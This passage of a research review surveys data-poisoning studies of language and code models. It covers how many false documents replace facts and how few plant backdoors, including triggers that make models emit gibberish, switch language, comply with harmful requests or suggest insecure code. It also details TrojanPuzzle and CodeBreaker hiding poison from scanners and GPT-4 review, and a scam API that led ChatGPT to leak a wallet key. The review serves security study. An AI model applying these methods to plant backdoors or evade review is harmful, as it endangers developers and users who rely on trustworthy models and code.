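| Honest statements of the target fact in the new data | None added on purpose | From none to 90% of the data |
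| Unrelated text | None, or up to 99 samples per poisoned one | None |
| Outcome | Rise in wrong answers of any kind | Preference for the true or the planted answer |

The choice of targets is probably the most important difference. Nearly all the facts in the second study are common knowledge. Even its more specialised questions include the atomic number of gold, which must appear on many thousands of web pages. Comparing very common facts with fairly common ones gives little evidence about facts that appear in only three unpoisoned documents.

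The evidence for a frequency effect within those 52 facts is also weak. The study lists the questions that repeatedly did best and worst across its experiments. The cheetah question is among the best and one about the rubber object that hockey players hit (a puck, with "ball" as the false answer) is among the worst, though both are everyday facts. The false answer may matter more than the frequency of the true one, since "ball" already fits well in a sentence about hockey and little is needed to make a model choose it.

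The two outcome measures can diverge as well. Churina and colleagues measured preference as

ΔLL = log p(true answer) − log p(planted answer),

summed over all the tokens in each answer. A familiar fact usually starts with a large positive value and so has further to fall. It can show a bigger change in ΔLL than an obscure fact without the model's answer changing any more often. Longer answers can also produce larger differences.

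The ten topic pairs in the first study offer a wider contrast, so its result is the better evidence on whether obscurity matters. But page views are a rough measure of how many honest documents exist about a subject, especially an obscure one. The format of the poison may also matter, because question-and-answer pairs closely resemble the test questions, while a planted web page would normally be prose. Sparsity probably makes facts easier to replace in fine-tuning, but the size of the effect could be quite different in pretraining.

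### How many false documents it takes

A sufficiently concentrated attack can replace even a well-known fact. Tian and Rizoiu continued training eight models, with up to 48 billion parameters, on text that included 1,000 false statements about each targeted capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models then assigned a higher probability to the false capital than to the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. With 500 statements, the two smallest models still assigned a higher probability to the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

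The false capitals had much less influence when the models had to use the information. In a guessing game, a fixed program tried to pick out a country's capital from eight cards by asking a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was among four named cities. With models trained on the false capitals, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. However, some models that preferred the right capital when asked directly still led the program to the false one more often than before. A test that only asks for the altered fact can therefore overstate an attack's effect on later decisions, or miss it.

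Other researchers tested whether a model treated a false statement as true more generally, and they needed more documents or got weaker results. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts. The belief rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, but only to 0.32 with 500. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), implanting a false fact typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and less plausible facts needed more.

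These figures range from a couple of hundred samples to 10,000 documents, and much of the spread comes from different definitions of success. Making a model give one wrong date takes less poisoned data than making it treat the date as true in open conversation. Plausibility also matters, and may give attackers another advantage with obscure subjects. A wrong founding year for Lattice Semiconductor contradicts little of what a model has learned, while Berlin as the capital of France contradicts a great deal.

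### Medical misinformation in pretraining

The best-known attack on factual content in a pretraining corpus concerns medicine. Alber and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, simulated an attacker who adds AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, one of the training sets in which Kandpal and colleagues had counted facts. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, and standard medical benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned. One of the team's examples is a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. (The team also developed a screen that checks a model's output against a graph of medical knowledge.)

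Even 0.001% of a training set can be many documents. In a set of 100 billion tokens, it is a million tokens, or 2,000 documents of 500 tokens each. Other researchers needed a number in that range to implant one false fact by further training, and the poison-pill experiment used 200 samples.

The medical study is important because its poison was part of pretraining, so the same corpus also contained unpoisoned medical text. As Tian and Rizoiu note, it also compared poisoned models with unpoisoned ones and had clinicians judge the generated passages without knowing which model produced them. But an increase in harmful passages is a broader outcome than the replacement of one fact. A model might give more dangerous advice on a subject while still answering most factual questions about it correctly. The main result also does not show whether a rare disease would require less poison than a common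 one.

### When training documents contradict each other

Researchers have put conflicting facts into training data in several experiments that they did not frame as attacks. The experiments mostly use invented people, who can't appear in the model's earlier training data, so researchers can control all the training text about them.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote biographies of 1,000 fictional people in two conflicting versions, each in a different style and repeated across five documents. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B preferred facts from newspaper-style documents over those from novel-style ones 64% of the time, and facts from correctly spelled documents over those from misspelled ones 60% of the time. The preference for newspaper style over social media style was stronger in larger models. Style can therefore affect which version a model learns even when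 both appear in the same number of documents, and an attacker who writes like a newspaper may need fewer documents.

They also examined where such preferences come from. They attributed the conflicting claims about some people to two sets of invented newspapers and added biographies that agreed with one set more often than with the other. The model then favored the set that usually agreed with the majority, even for other people about whom each side had only one document. This suggests that poison pills, which are accurate except for one detail, may have an advantage. If a model learns that a kind of source is usually right, it may give more weight to that source's one false claim. No one seems to have tested this with an attack.

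Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, examined the internal activity of models trained on two contradictory biographies for each of 1,000 people and a single biography for each of another 1,000. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, confidence in an answer rose through roughly the first 40 layers whether or not the training data conflicted. In the last few layers, confidence fell in the model trained on contradictions but rose in a model trained on consistent biographies. Three other models showed the same pattern. Churina and colleagues also found the effect of poisoning concentrated in late layers. They could restore the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases by copying internal activity from an unpoisoned version, so poisoning does not always erase the original fact. Pham and colleagues did not vary the number of documents on each side, however, so their work shows where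 a conflict appears in the model but not how much false text is needed to replace a fact.

Honest mistakes in little-read legal texts can evidently cause the same problem without an attacker, even after a correction is published. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 corrected passages and found that 45% of their decisive answers gave the erroneous version, about what random choice would produce. When shown both passages, labelled as original and correction, the models chose the corrected one 92.9% of the time. They could use the information about which version applied, but apparently had not learned it. Their training data may have included both versions or neither.

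### The missing experiment

No published pretraining experiment appears to vary the number of accurate documents about a fact while keeping the number of false ones fixed. In the closest studies, Krestnikov trained models from scratch but varied the balance of true and false solutions to mathematical problems, while Churina and colleagues varied the balance of true and false statements about real facts, but in models that had already learned those facts. Each false statement Churina and colleagues added also replaced a true one.

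*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) does hold the poison count fixed. Its fine-tuning experiments try to give a model a hidden persona using 600 poisoned examples and up to 20,000 clean ones. Adding clean examples sometimes made the persona stronger, but the effect depended heavily on the kind of clean data, and with general instruction data the persona almost never appeared. A persona is not a fact, so these results can't be applied directly to replacing facts, but they are a reason not to treat all clean data as interchangeable. Adding WikiText to a set of poison pills may have a very different effect from adding accurate articles about the target.

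Fictional biographies would make the missing test fairly simple. Researchers could add 100 documents with a false birthplace for each person to a pretraining corpus, along with 0, 3, 30, 300 or 3,000 documents with the true one, depending on the person, and then repeat the training with a larger corpus. If models roughly average their training data, they should usually give the false birthplace when there are 30 true documents and the true one when there are 300, whatever the size of the corpus. If consistent poison has an advantage beyond the number of documents, models should also give the false birthplace in some cases where true documents heavily outnumber false ones. Running the test with true and false documents mixed throughout training, and then again with the false ones last, would show how much of the poison's success in fine-tuning came from the order of the documents.

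## Why triggers need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents

Researchers know more about how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor than about how many it takes to replace a fact. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor whether the model was trained on 6 billion tokens or 260 billion, probably because almost no clean documents contain an invented trigger. This explanation suggests that the result stops applying when many clean documents cover the target, as they do for a well-known fact.

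### Seventy-two poisoned models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that an influential 2022 study found to be the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data, for a total of eight combinations of model and dataset size. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents and repeated every run with three random seeds, which makes 72 models.

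Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text from the Pile, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens, which read as gibberish. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. The backdoor is a denial-of-service attack, since it makes the model useless wherever the trigger appears. The researchers chose this attack because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers shows up only after a model has learned to refuse.

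To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores far higher than ordinary prose. A rise of 50 indicated noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The attack failed with 100, so the threshold lies between 100 and 250, but the researchers tested no number in between.

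The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. At the standard ratio of training tokens to parameters, that was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model, but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If success had depended on the poisoned fraction, the largest model would have needed nearly 5,500 documents to match the smallest. The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training across model sizes. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for all the models overlapped once they had been trained on the same share of those documents.

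This comparison is weakened by the fact that the larger models were also trained on larger datasets. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, so the extra clean text may have weakened the poison's effect while the extra parameters strengthened it. The runs with half and double the data separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range of dataset sizes and only for the smaller models.

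### German text and harmful requests

Further experiments kept the model the same and varied the data. In one set, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout training. Each poisoned sample contained a trigger phrase of three invented Latin-sounding words followed by 300 tokens of German, to train the model to switch from English to German after the phrase. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples used in training.

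The arrangement of the samples made some difference. Models adjust their parameters once per batch of training data, and the attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. Poisoned documents scattered across the web would rarely end up with many in the same batch.

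They also started from copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and almost at the end. They trained each copy on entirely poisoned batches, at the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment). All three learned the backdoor within four batches, so the amount of clean text a model had already been trained on made little difference. But four batches contain about 4,100 samples, many times more than the 250 documents in the main experiment, so the number needed was steady within each experiment but differed between them.

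In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with the trigger. Raising the amount of training data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the number of poisoned samples the attack needed. They repeated the German experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned samples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. Each experiment used a single model, so differences in model size cannot explain these results.

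The word "nearly" in "nearly constant" comes from a formula that they fitted to the GPT-3.5 results,

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count. According to this formula, a hundredfold increase in data, from 1,000 samples to 100,000, raises the poison count needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well. For the Pythia experiments, the best fit did not include the size of the dataset at all.

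Other training settings mattered far more. Raising the learning rate for GPT-3.5 sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

Training on clean text can still weaken a backdoor after the poison stops. In the Pythia experiments, the success rate started near 100% however the researchers had mixed in the poison, then declined slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data. The speed of the decline depended on the mixing method. In the Llama experiments, where the poison came first, success fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean samples. When poison is scattered throughout a pretraining run, each new poisoned document can offset some of this forgetting, and only the training after the last one is free of poison.

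### A trigger has almost no competition

Peng and colleagues' simplified picture of memory, in which each false statement moves a model's answer part of the way towards the planted one, helps to explain the constant. Suppose that each poisoned document closes a share g of the remaining gap between what the model does after the trigger and what the attacker wants. After m documents, the remaining share of the gap is

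(1 − g)^m.

If g were 1%, 100 poisoned documents would leave 37% of the gap and 250 would leave 8%. The 1% is made up, but the expression does not include the size of the clean dataset. Apart from causing some forgetting, another billion clean pages about cooking or football would not change the gap, because none of them shows what should follow the trigger. A higher learning rate increases g, which fits the results for GPT-3.5.

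A false fact competes with true statements in the training data, and the number of those statements grows with the corpus. Doubling the amount of web text roughly doubles the number of statements that Paris is the capital of France, but adds essentially no text containing a phrase the attacker made up.

However, the trigger a model learns may differ from the exact phrase in the poison. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned small models to spot malicious prompts and planted a backdoor that made them pass any prompt starting with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". (RFCs are numbered documents that describe internet standards.) Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned to respond to almost any mention of an RFC, while Llama 3.2 1B learned to respond to the word "per". If something similar happened in pretraining, the relevant clean count would include every unpoisoned page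 containing the word the model had learned, and could be very large.

Lelle also tried a trigger made mostly of common English words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". With 25 poisoned examples it worked 79% of the time, compared with 100% for the RFC trigger. The gap is consistent with common words facing more competition, but the second trigger was also twice as long, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

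### A simple model of how much poison is needed

The difference between triggers and facts can be put in a formula. It is an illustration, not a finding from any study:

poison needed = max(k, r × c).

The attacker needs k or rc poisoned documents, whichever is larger. Here k is the minimum number of exposures a model needs to learn the behaviour when nothing contradicts it, c is the number of clean documents, and r is the number of poisoned documents needed to offset each clean document.

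In the table, k is 250, the number from the gibberish experiment, and r is 1, meaning that one false document cancels one true one. The corpus then doubles, and the added text is assumed to have the same mix of subjects.

| Target | Clean count | Poison needed | Clean count after doubling | Poison needed after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trigger | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Fact in 40 documents | 40 | 250 | 80 | 250 |
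| Fact in 100,000 documents | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

As the corpus grows, the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for the trigger and the rare fact. For the common fact, the number doubles when the corpus doubles, so the poisoned fraction stays constant. The older assumption that attackers need a fixed share of the data would therefore be right for well-covered subjects.

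The number of poisoned documents needed for the rare fact is also constant only temporarily. It rises above k once the clean count c exceeds k/r, which is 250 documents in this example. Two more doublings of the corpus would bring the rare fact to 320 clean documents, and from then on the attacker would need more poison each time the corpus grew. The number needed stays at k for any corpus size only if the target's clean count remains zero.

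The values of k and r are uncertain, and r may well be lower than 1. In the Nightshade study's generator trained from scratch, 500 mislabelled pictures usually prevailed over about 2,260 related clean ones, which suggests an r of roughly 0.2. But Krestnikov's language models were almost evenly split when consistent errors were as common as correct solutions, which suggests an r close to 1. With an r of 0.2, attacking the fact in 100,000 documents would take 20,000 false ones, and the number needed would stay constant for facts with up to 1,250 honest documents. Consistent poison therefore reduces the number of false documents needed to attack a famous subject and widens the range of facts that count as rare, but the number needed for the famous subject still doubles when the corpus does.

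### Where the simple model fails

The formula conflicts most clearly with the poison pill results, in which 200 fine-tuning samples damaged even popular facts. If c includes every honest document from pretraining, the formula predicts no noticeable effect. If c includes only the honest documents in the fine-tuning data, popular and obscure topics should have been equally easy to corrupt, and they were not. Pretraining documents seem to count, but much less than fine-tuning documents.

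A better version of the formula would therefore give more weight to recent documents, by an amount that depends on the training schedule. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, poison worked best when spread evenly through the data. Poison at the beginning mostly failed, because clean training followed it. Poison at the end succeeded with about 100 or more samples when the learning rate was constant, but failed when the learning rate had shrunk towards zero by then. An attacker who publishes on the web cannot choose the order in which a developer trains on the pages.

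The minimum k also varies widely with the behaviour and the type of training. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately across 161 fine-tuning runs meant to teach an agent to make a hidden tool call. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded.

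| Planted behaviour | Training | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Passing malicious prompts (Lelle) | LoRA fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model | About 23 |
| Switching to German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 |
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | Between 100 and 250 |
| Hidden tool call (Pallakonda and colleagues) | LoRA fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model | 750 or more |

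These figures are based on different measures of success, and some involve repeated passes over the same data, so they cannot be used to rank the behaviours by difficulty. They do show that the number of poisoned documents needed is not always 250. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, for a given behaviour and training method, this number changes little as the amount of clean data grows.

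The formula may not always hold, because it assumes that a model will learn anything it sees often enough. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where this is false. The researchers mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to climb steadily only when their share passed 30%.

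One proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training fills it with the information that most reduces total prediction error for the space it takes up. A fact that makes up too small a share of the data is not learned, no matter how many times it appears in total. Larger models have more capacity, and the minimum share needed falls as a power of model size.

From the smallest to the largest model in Souly and colleagues' standard runs, the number of parameters rose about 22-fold and the poison fraction fell by the same factor. On Gu and colleagues' account, 250 documents could keep working because the critical share fell at least as quickly. If so, a small model trained on an enormous dataset might never learn the trigger from 250 documents. This is worth testing because developers often train small models on far more than 40 tokens per parameter, the most that Souly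 and colleagues tried. The comparison between the two studies is loose, however, because a single trigger rule takes up much less of a model's capacity than 320,000 biographies.

### Do larger models need less poison?

Among the studies here, only Lelle measured the poison count at two sizes of the same model family, and the larger model needed fewer poisoned examples. Lelle defined reliable success as a rate of at least 90% with little variation between runs. Reaching it took 23 poisoned examples for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 15 for the 7-billion-parameter one. With five examples, the attack never worked on the smaller model but succeeded 26% of the time on the larger one, with wide differences between runs.

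*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a study of models that write code for designing computer chips, similarly reports that the average success rate of three backdoor attacks rose from 78.6% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% in one with 14 billion. It attributes the rise to larger models' greater capacity to memorise the planted patterns.

Results across different model families are much less regular. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested backdoors in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests worked 72% to 82% of the time at 8 and 12 billion parameters but was weak at 4 billion and below. A second backdoor, which caused misclassification, worked nearly every time at 1 and 4 billion but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, the model most susceptible to the first attack. A third, which changed the sentiment of a model's answers,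 worked at four sizes but failed at 7 and 70 billion. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also found no clear trend between 1 and 4 billion parameters. With 1% of the data poisoned, one attack succeeded 64% to 72% of the time across three models. Differences in how developers built and trained these models may matter more than size.

When poison has no trigger and favours one existing subject over another, its success depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that, at the same poison fraction, the effect on freshly pretrained models stayed roughly stable as model size increased. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured subject by 18.6 percentage points, and poisoning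 0.001% raised it by 3 points. The simple formula predicts this dependence on the fraction for subjects with plenty of honest coverage, but the experiment did not vary that coverage. After instruction tuning, the larger models kept less of the effect.

A number of poisoned documents that is enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining may be far too small for the backdoor to survive post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) found that 250 poisoned documents left no working backdoor in post-trained agents of any size tested, although success rose with model size when 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

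The evidence therefore gives no reason to expect that size protects a model from triggers. It is harder to say whether a frontier model would need fewer than 250 documents, about the same number or many more, because the largest model pretrained in these experiments had 13 billion parameters.

### Two mathematical theories

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical reason why very small poison fractions can work. They analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker moves a fraction π of the points in one class a distance α in some direction and gives them the wrong label. The direction is the trigger, and α is its strength.

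A neuron that cannot learn new features can only tilt the line it draws between the classes. The poison's effect on a point with the trigger is then proportional to πα². A neuron that can learn a feature develops a detector for the trigger, which adds an effect proportional to πα⁴. An attacker who wants to keep the effect the same as the poison gets rarer must strengthen the trigger according to

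α ∝ π^(−1/2) without feature learning, or α ∝ π^(−1/4) with it.

If the poison fraction falls a hundredfold, the trigger has to be ten times stronger in a model that doesn't learn features, but only about 3.2 times stronger in one that does. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes in either case. Modern networks learn features, so estimates based on simpler models can make backdoors look much harder to plant than they are.

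Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism behind the near-constant count, but it better explains why backdoors need so little poisoned data than why the count is nearly constant. Keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed in 22 times as much text makes the poison fraction 22 times smaller. Under the theory, the trigger would then need to be about 2.2 times stronger, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. It is also unclear what would make a written phrase 2.2 times stronger. The theory's main tests used poison fractions of 1% or more, thousands of times higher than in the largest pretraining run.

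The other theory concerns general text quality, not attack success, although its title might suggest otherwise. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when a fraction ε of its training tokens is corrupt. They define the damage as

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a clean one) − 1,

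and find that it roughly follows Cε^a, where C and the exponent a depend on model size and how long training has run.

They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε, the exponent should generally be 2, so halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter. To explain why the exponents in their experiments were not whole numbers, they built a solvable model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information and training limits the influence of any one example. If q describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the model, and 2 − 2/q when data is far more plentiful. For q = 4 these are about 0.67 and 1.5. The same poison fraction can therefore do very different amounts of general damage, depending on how much data there is relative to the model's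 size.

Halder and colleagues used larger poison fractions than backdoor studies do, and they say they did not measure attack success. We can't use their exponents to calculate how many documents a trigger needs, because a backdoor can work perfectly while general quality stays the same. One of Souly and colleagues' poisoned Pythia models scored within one percentage point of the original on each of eight standard benchmarks.

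## Rare libraries and API patterns in code models

In code, clean examples compete with poisoned ones, much as true statements compete with false ones in ordinary text. Most libraries, or packages of ready-made code that other programs import, have few clean examples because programmers use the same few libraries in project after project, while thousands of others appear in only a handful of files.

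*Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025) counted how often Python code used each of 39,841 packages. About 42% of the packages appeared in a single file and 78% in ten or fewer, while eleven appeared in more than 50,000. *So Much in So Little* (2022) reports that 55% of the libraries in 7,132 Python projects appeared in only one project. The most popular 0.4% of libraries account for half of all imports in Stack Overflow posts about Python, according to *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024).

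AI-written code may be making library use more uneven. Every model tested in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib the most, by a clear margin.

### What models know about rare functions

Popular software also has rarely used parts. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, where an API is the set of functions that a library or service offers to other programs. They wrote 622 short Python tasks, each of which stopped just before a call to a function in Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services, and counted how often each function occurred in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. A model passed a task if its call fitted the function's documented arguments.

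| Occurrences in The Stack v2 | GPT-4o | StarCoder2-15B | DeepSeekCoder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 93.7% | 88.8% | 79.0% |
| 11 to 100 | 78.7% | 57.3% | 22.7% |
| 10 or fewer | 38.6% | 24.7% | 5.2% |

On rare functions, the models called functions that don't exist, chose the wrong function or passed the wrong arguments. These models are now old, and newer ones presumably do better on all three rows.

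When a model knows little about a function, any example it has can matter a great deal. Adding the correct specification to the prompt raised the average score of StarCoder2-3B, a smaller relative of the model in the table, from 42% to 87%. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025), models without documentation solved 56% of tasks that used pandas but only 18% to 41% of those that used four less common libraries. Documentation helped, but much less when the researchers removed its example code, so working code seems especially useful. The specification and documentation were in the prompt, not the training data, but the results suggest that a model asked about a rare library will copy whatever examples it has, including bad ones.

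### Poisoned autocompletion

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) carried out the first poisoning attack on code-completion models in *You Autocomplete Me*. The attack was meant to make the model suggest an insecure option whenever a programmer reached a security decision. The three insecure options were a weak encryption mode, an obsolete protocol for secure connections, and a low number of iterations when turning a password into an encryption key. In some versions, the bad suggestion was meant to appear only in the files of one chosen project, which the model could recognise from features such as a copyright line or the name of an imported module.

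The researchers attacked a system based on GPT-2, with over 100 million parameters, and a Microsoft autocompleter called Pythia, which is unrelated to the later open models of that name. Both were trained on 2,800 popular Python repositories plus the poisoned files. For an attack on all users, 800 files contained the insecure choice, and in some cases the researchers added other files to preserve accuracy elsewhere. The GPT-2 system then made the weak cipher mode its first suggestion in 100% of test files, up from 0%. The rate rose from 2% to 91% for the obsolete protocol and from 1% to 77% for the low iteration count. Results on Pythia were less consistent, and the cipher attack never made the weak mode its first suggestion.

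Targeting a single project was harder. After training on 3,000 insecure files and 3,000 secure ones for contrast, the GPT-2 system ranked the insecure option first in 38% to 50% of the target project's files, but also in 22% to 25% of files from other projects.

Only 2% of the repositories in the training data, or about 56, contained code that set a mode for AES, a standard cipher, so the 800 poisoned files may have outnumbered the clean files that did so. Schuster and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean code, so the effect of any imbalance is unknown.

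The insecure code was barely disguised, so a defender who knew what to look for could have searched for it. Detection was difficult without that knowledge. Two methods that use unusual patterns in a model's internal activity to detect poisoning wrongly flagged 18% to 90% of clean inputs, even though the researchers gave the defender examples of the attacker's files.

### Hiding the poison from scanners

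Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) designed *TrojanPuzzle*, a poisoning attack, to evade static analysis tools, which many developers use to search code for known dangerous patterns without running it. They aimed to make a model suggest insecure code in four common situations in web and database programming. They fine-tuned CodeGen, an open model with 350 million parameters, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned.

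TrojanPuzzle hides the poisoned code in docstrings, explanatory text that scanners usually ignore, and leaves out a telltale word. In each copy of a poisoned file, a random word replaces the missing one and also appears in an earlier line, so the model learns to copy the word from that line into its suggestion. In a real project, the earlier line often already contains the missing word, so the model suggests the complete dangerous code even though no poisoned file contained all of it.

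An attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of ten suggestions was insecure. Visible poison succeeded on 42% of prompts, the docstring version on 41% and TrojanPuzzle on 20%. When the fine-tuning data was doubled to 160,000 files with the same 160 poisoned ones, the rates were 36%, 35% and 20%. This fits the later finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. A model with 2.7 billion parameters was slightly less vulnerable.

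A scanner can still catch the insecure code when the poisoned model generates it. CodeBreaker, which Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, disguises the generated code too. They had GPT-4 rewrite insecure code repeatedly until it passed five static analysis tools and still worked. A more heavily disguised version also passed a review by GPT-4.

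The attack used the same amount of poison as TrojanPuzzle, 160 files among 80,000, and the same 350-million-parameter model. It was tested on web templates, with a particular comment as the trigger. After one pass through data poisoned with the version that evades static analysis, the model produced at least one insecure suggestion for 25 of 40 prompts with the trigger and one of 40 without it. With the version that also evades detection by GPT-4, it did so for 23 prompts with the trigger and one without it.

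The attack was less precise when the trigger was an ordinary import line. It worked on 28 of 40 prompts with the trigger and on 16 of 40 without it. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) lists rarity in natural code as a requirement for triggers, because ordinary code would otherwise set off the backdoor.

### Four targets with different amounts of honest code

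The TrojanPuzzle experiments come closest to comparing rare and common targets, although that was not their purpose. Aghakhani and colleagues counted the files relevant to each vulnerability in about 40% of their code collection and drew the clean fine-tuning files from another 40%. If relevant code was equally common in both parts, these counts give an estimate of how many relevant clean files each fine-tuning run included.

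| What the insecure code allows | Relevant files counted | Estimated honest files among 80,000 | Earlier occurrences of the insecure code | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files outside a permitted folder | 88 | 29 | 504 | Among the highest |
| Injecting commands into a database query | 249 | 81 | Not given | In between |
| Running code hidden in a data file | 862 | 280 | 87 | Among the highest |
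| Injecting scripts into a web page | 1,345 | 437 | 7 | Lowest |

Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the poor result in the last row to the rarity of the insecure code. It occurred only seven times in 18,310 repositories, so the model had to learn something almost new. But this target also had the most unpoisoned code to counteract the attack. The file-reading attack, which succeeded on as many as 80% of prompts, had the least.

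Honest code alone doesn't explain the result of the data-file attack, which worked well against an estimated 280 honest files. Four targets are too few to separate the two influences, but they raise the possibility that rarity can also make an attack harder. A little-used library has few honest examples to outweigh, but if the insecure way of using it is also unfamiliar, the attacker may need more files to teach it.

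### Newer models and a real theft

Recent attacks work on newer models and use subtler poison. In *Poison with Style* (2026), the trigger is the programmer's coding style. One poisoned version of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code with a certain input-checking flaw 91% of the time when the style was present and 6% when it wasn't. Hu and colleagues have backdoored command-line agents by poisoning their pretraining data.

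*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack targeting Beautiful Soup, a very popular library for extracting information from web pages. The researchers altered 200 of 20,000 fine-tuning examples, none of them about web extraction. The model then imported a nonexistent package with a nearly identical name in 98% of tests. The library's popularity evidently gave little protection against concentrated poison in fine-tuning, which also damaged models' knowledge of well-known facts in the poison-pill experiments.

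None of these studies compares rare libraries with common ones, and no published experiment appears to poison both with the same number of files. This may be partly because researchers reuse each other's targets. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), for example, takes its poisoned data from CodeBreaker. Attackers may also have less interest in rare targets. *MT4DP* (2025), a study of code search tools, explains that attackers of these tools choose common words because hardly anyone searches for rare ones.

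The best real-world evidence involves pump.fun, a cryptocurrency trading platform with no official API. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT in November 2024 for a program to buy cryptocurrency on the platform. The code sent the user's wallet key to a scam address, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. Scammers had spread documentation for a fake trading API across GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and the developer platform Postman, and there was no official documentation to compete with it.

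Chen and colleagues then turned the contents of known scam sites into ordinary programming requests. Four models from 2024 produced code containing a malicious web address in 4.2% of cases. Seven models from 2025 did so 13% to 47% of the time on a harder set of 1,377 requests that had fooled all four older models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to contaminated training data. That is the most likely explanation for code written without web search, but they infer it from the models' answers without tracing the addresses to particular training documents.

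### Packages that do not exist

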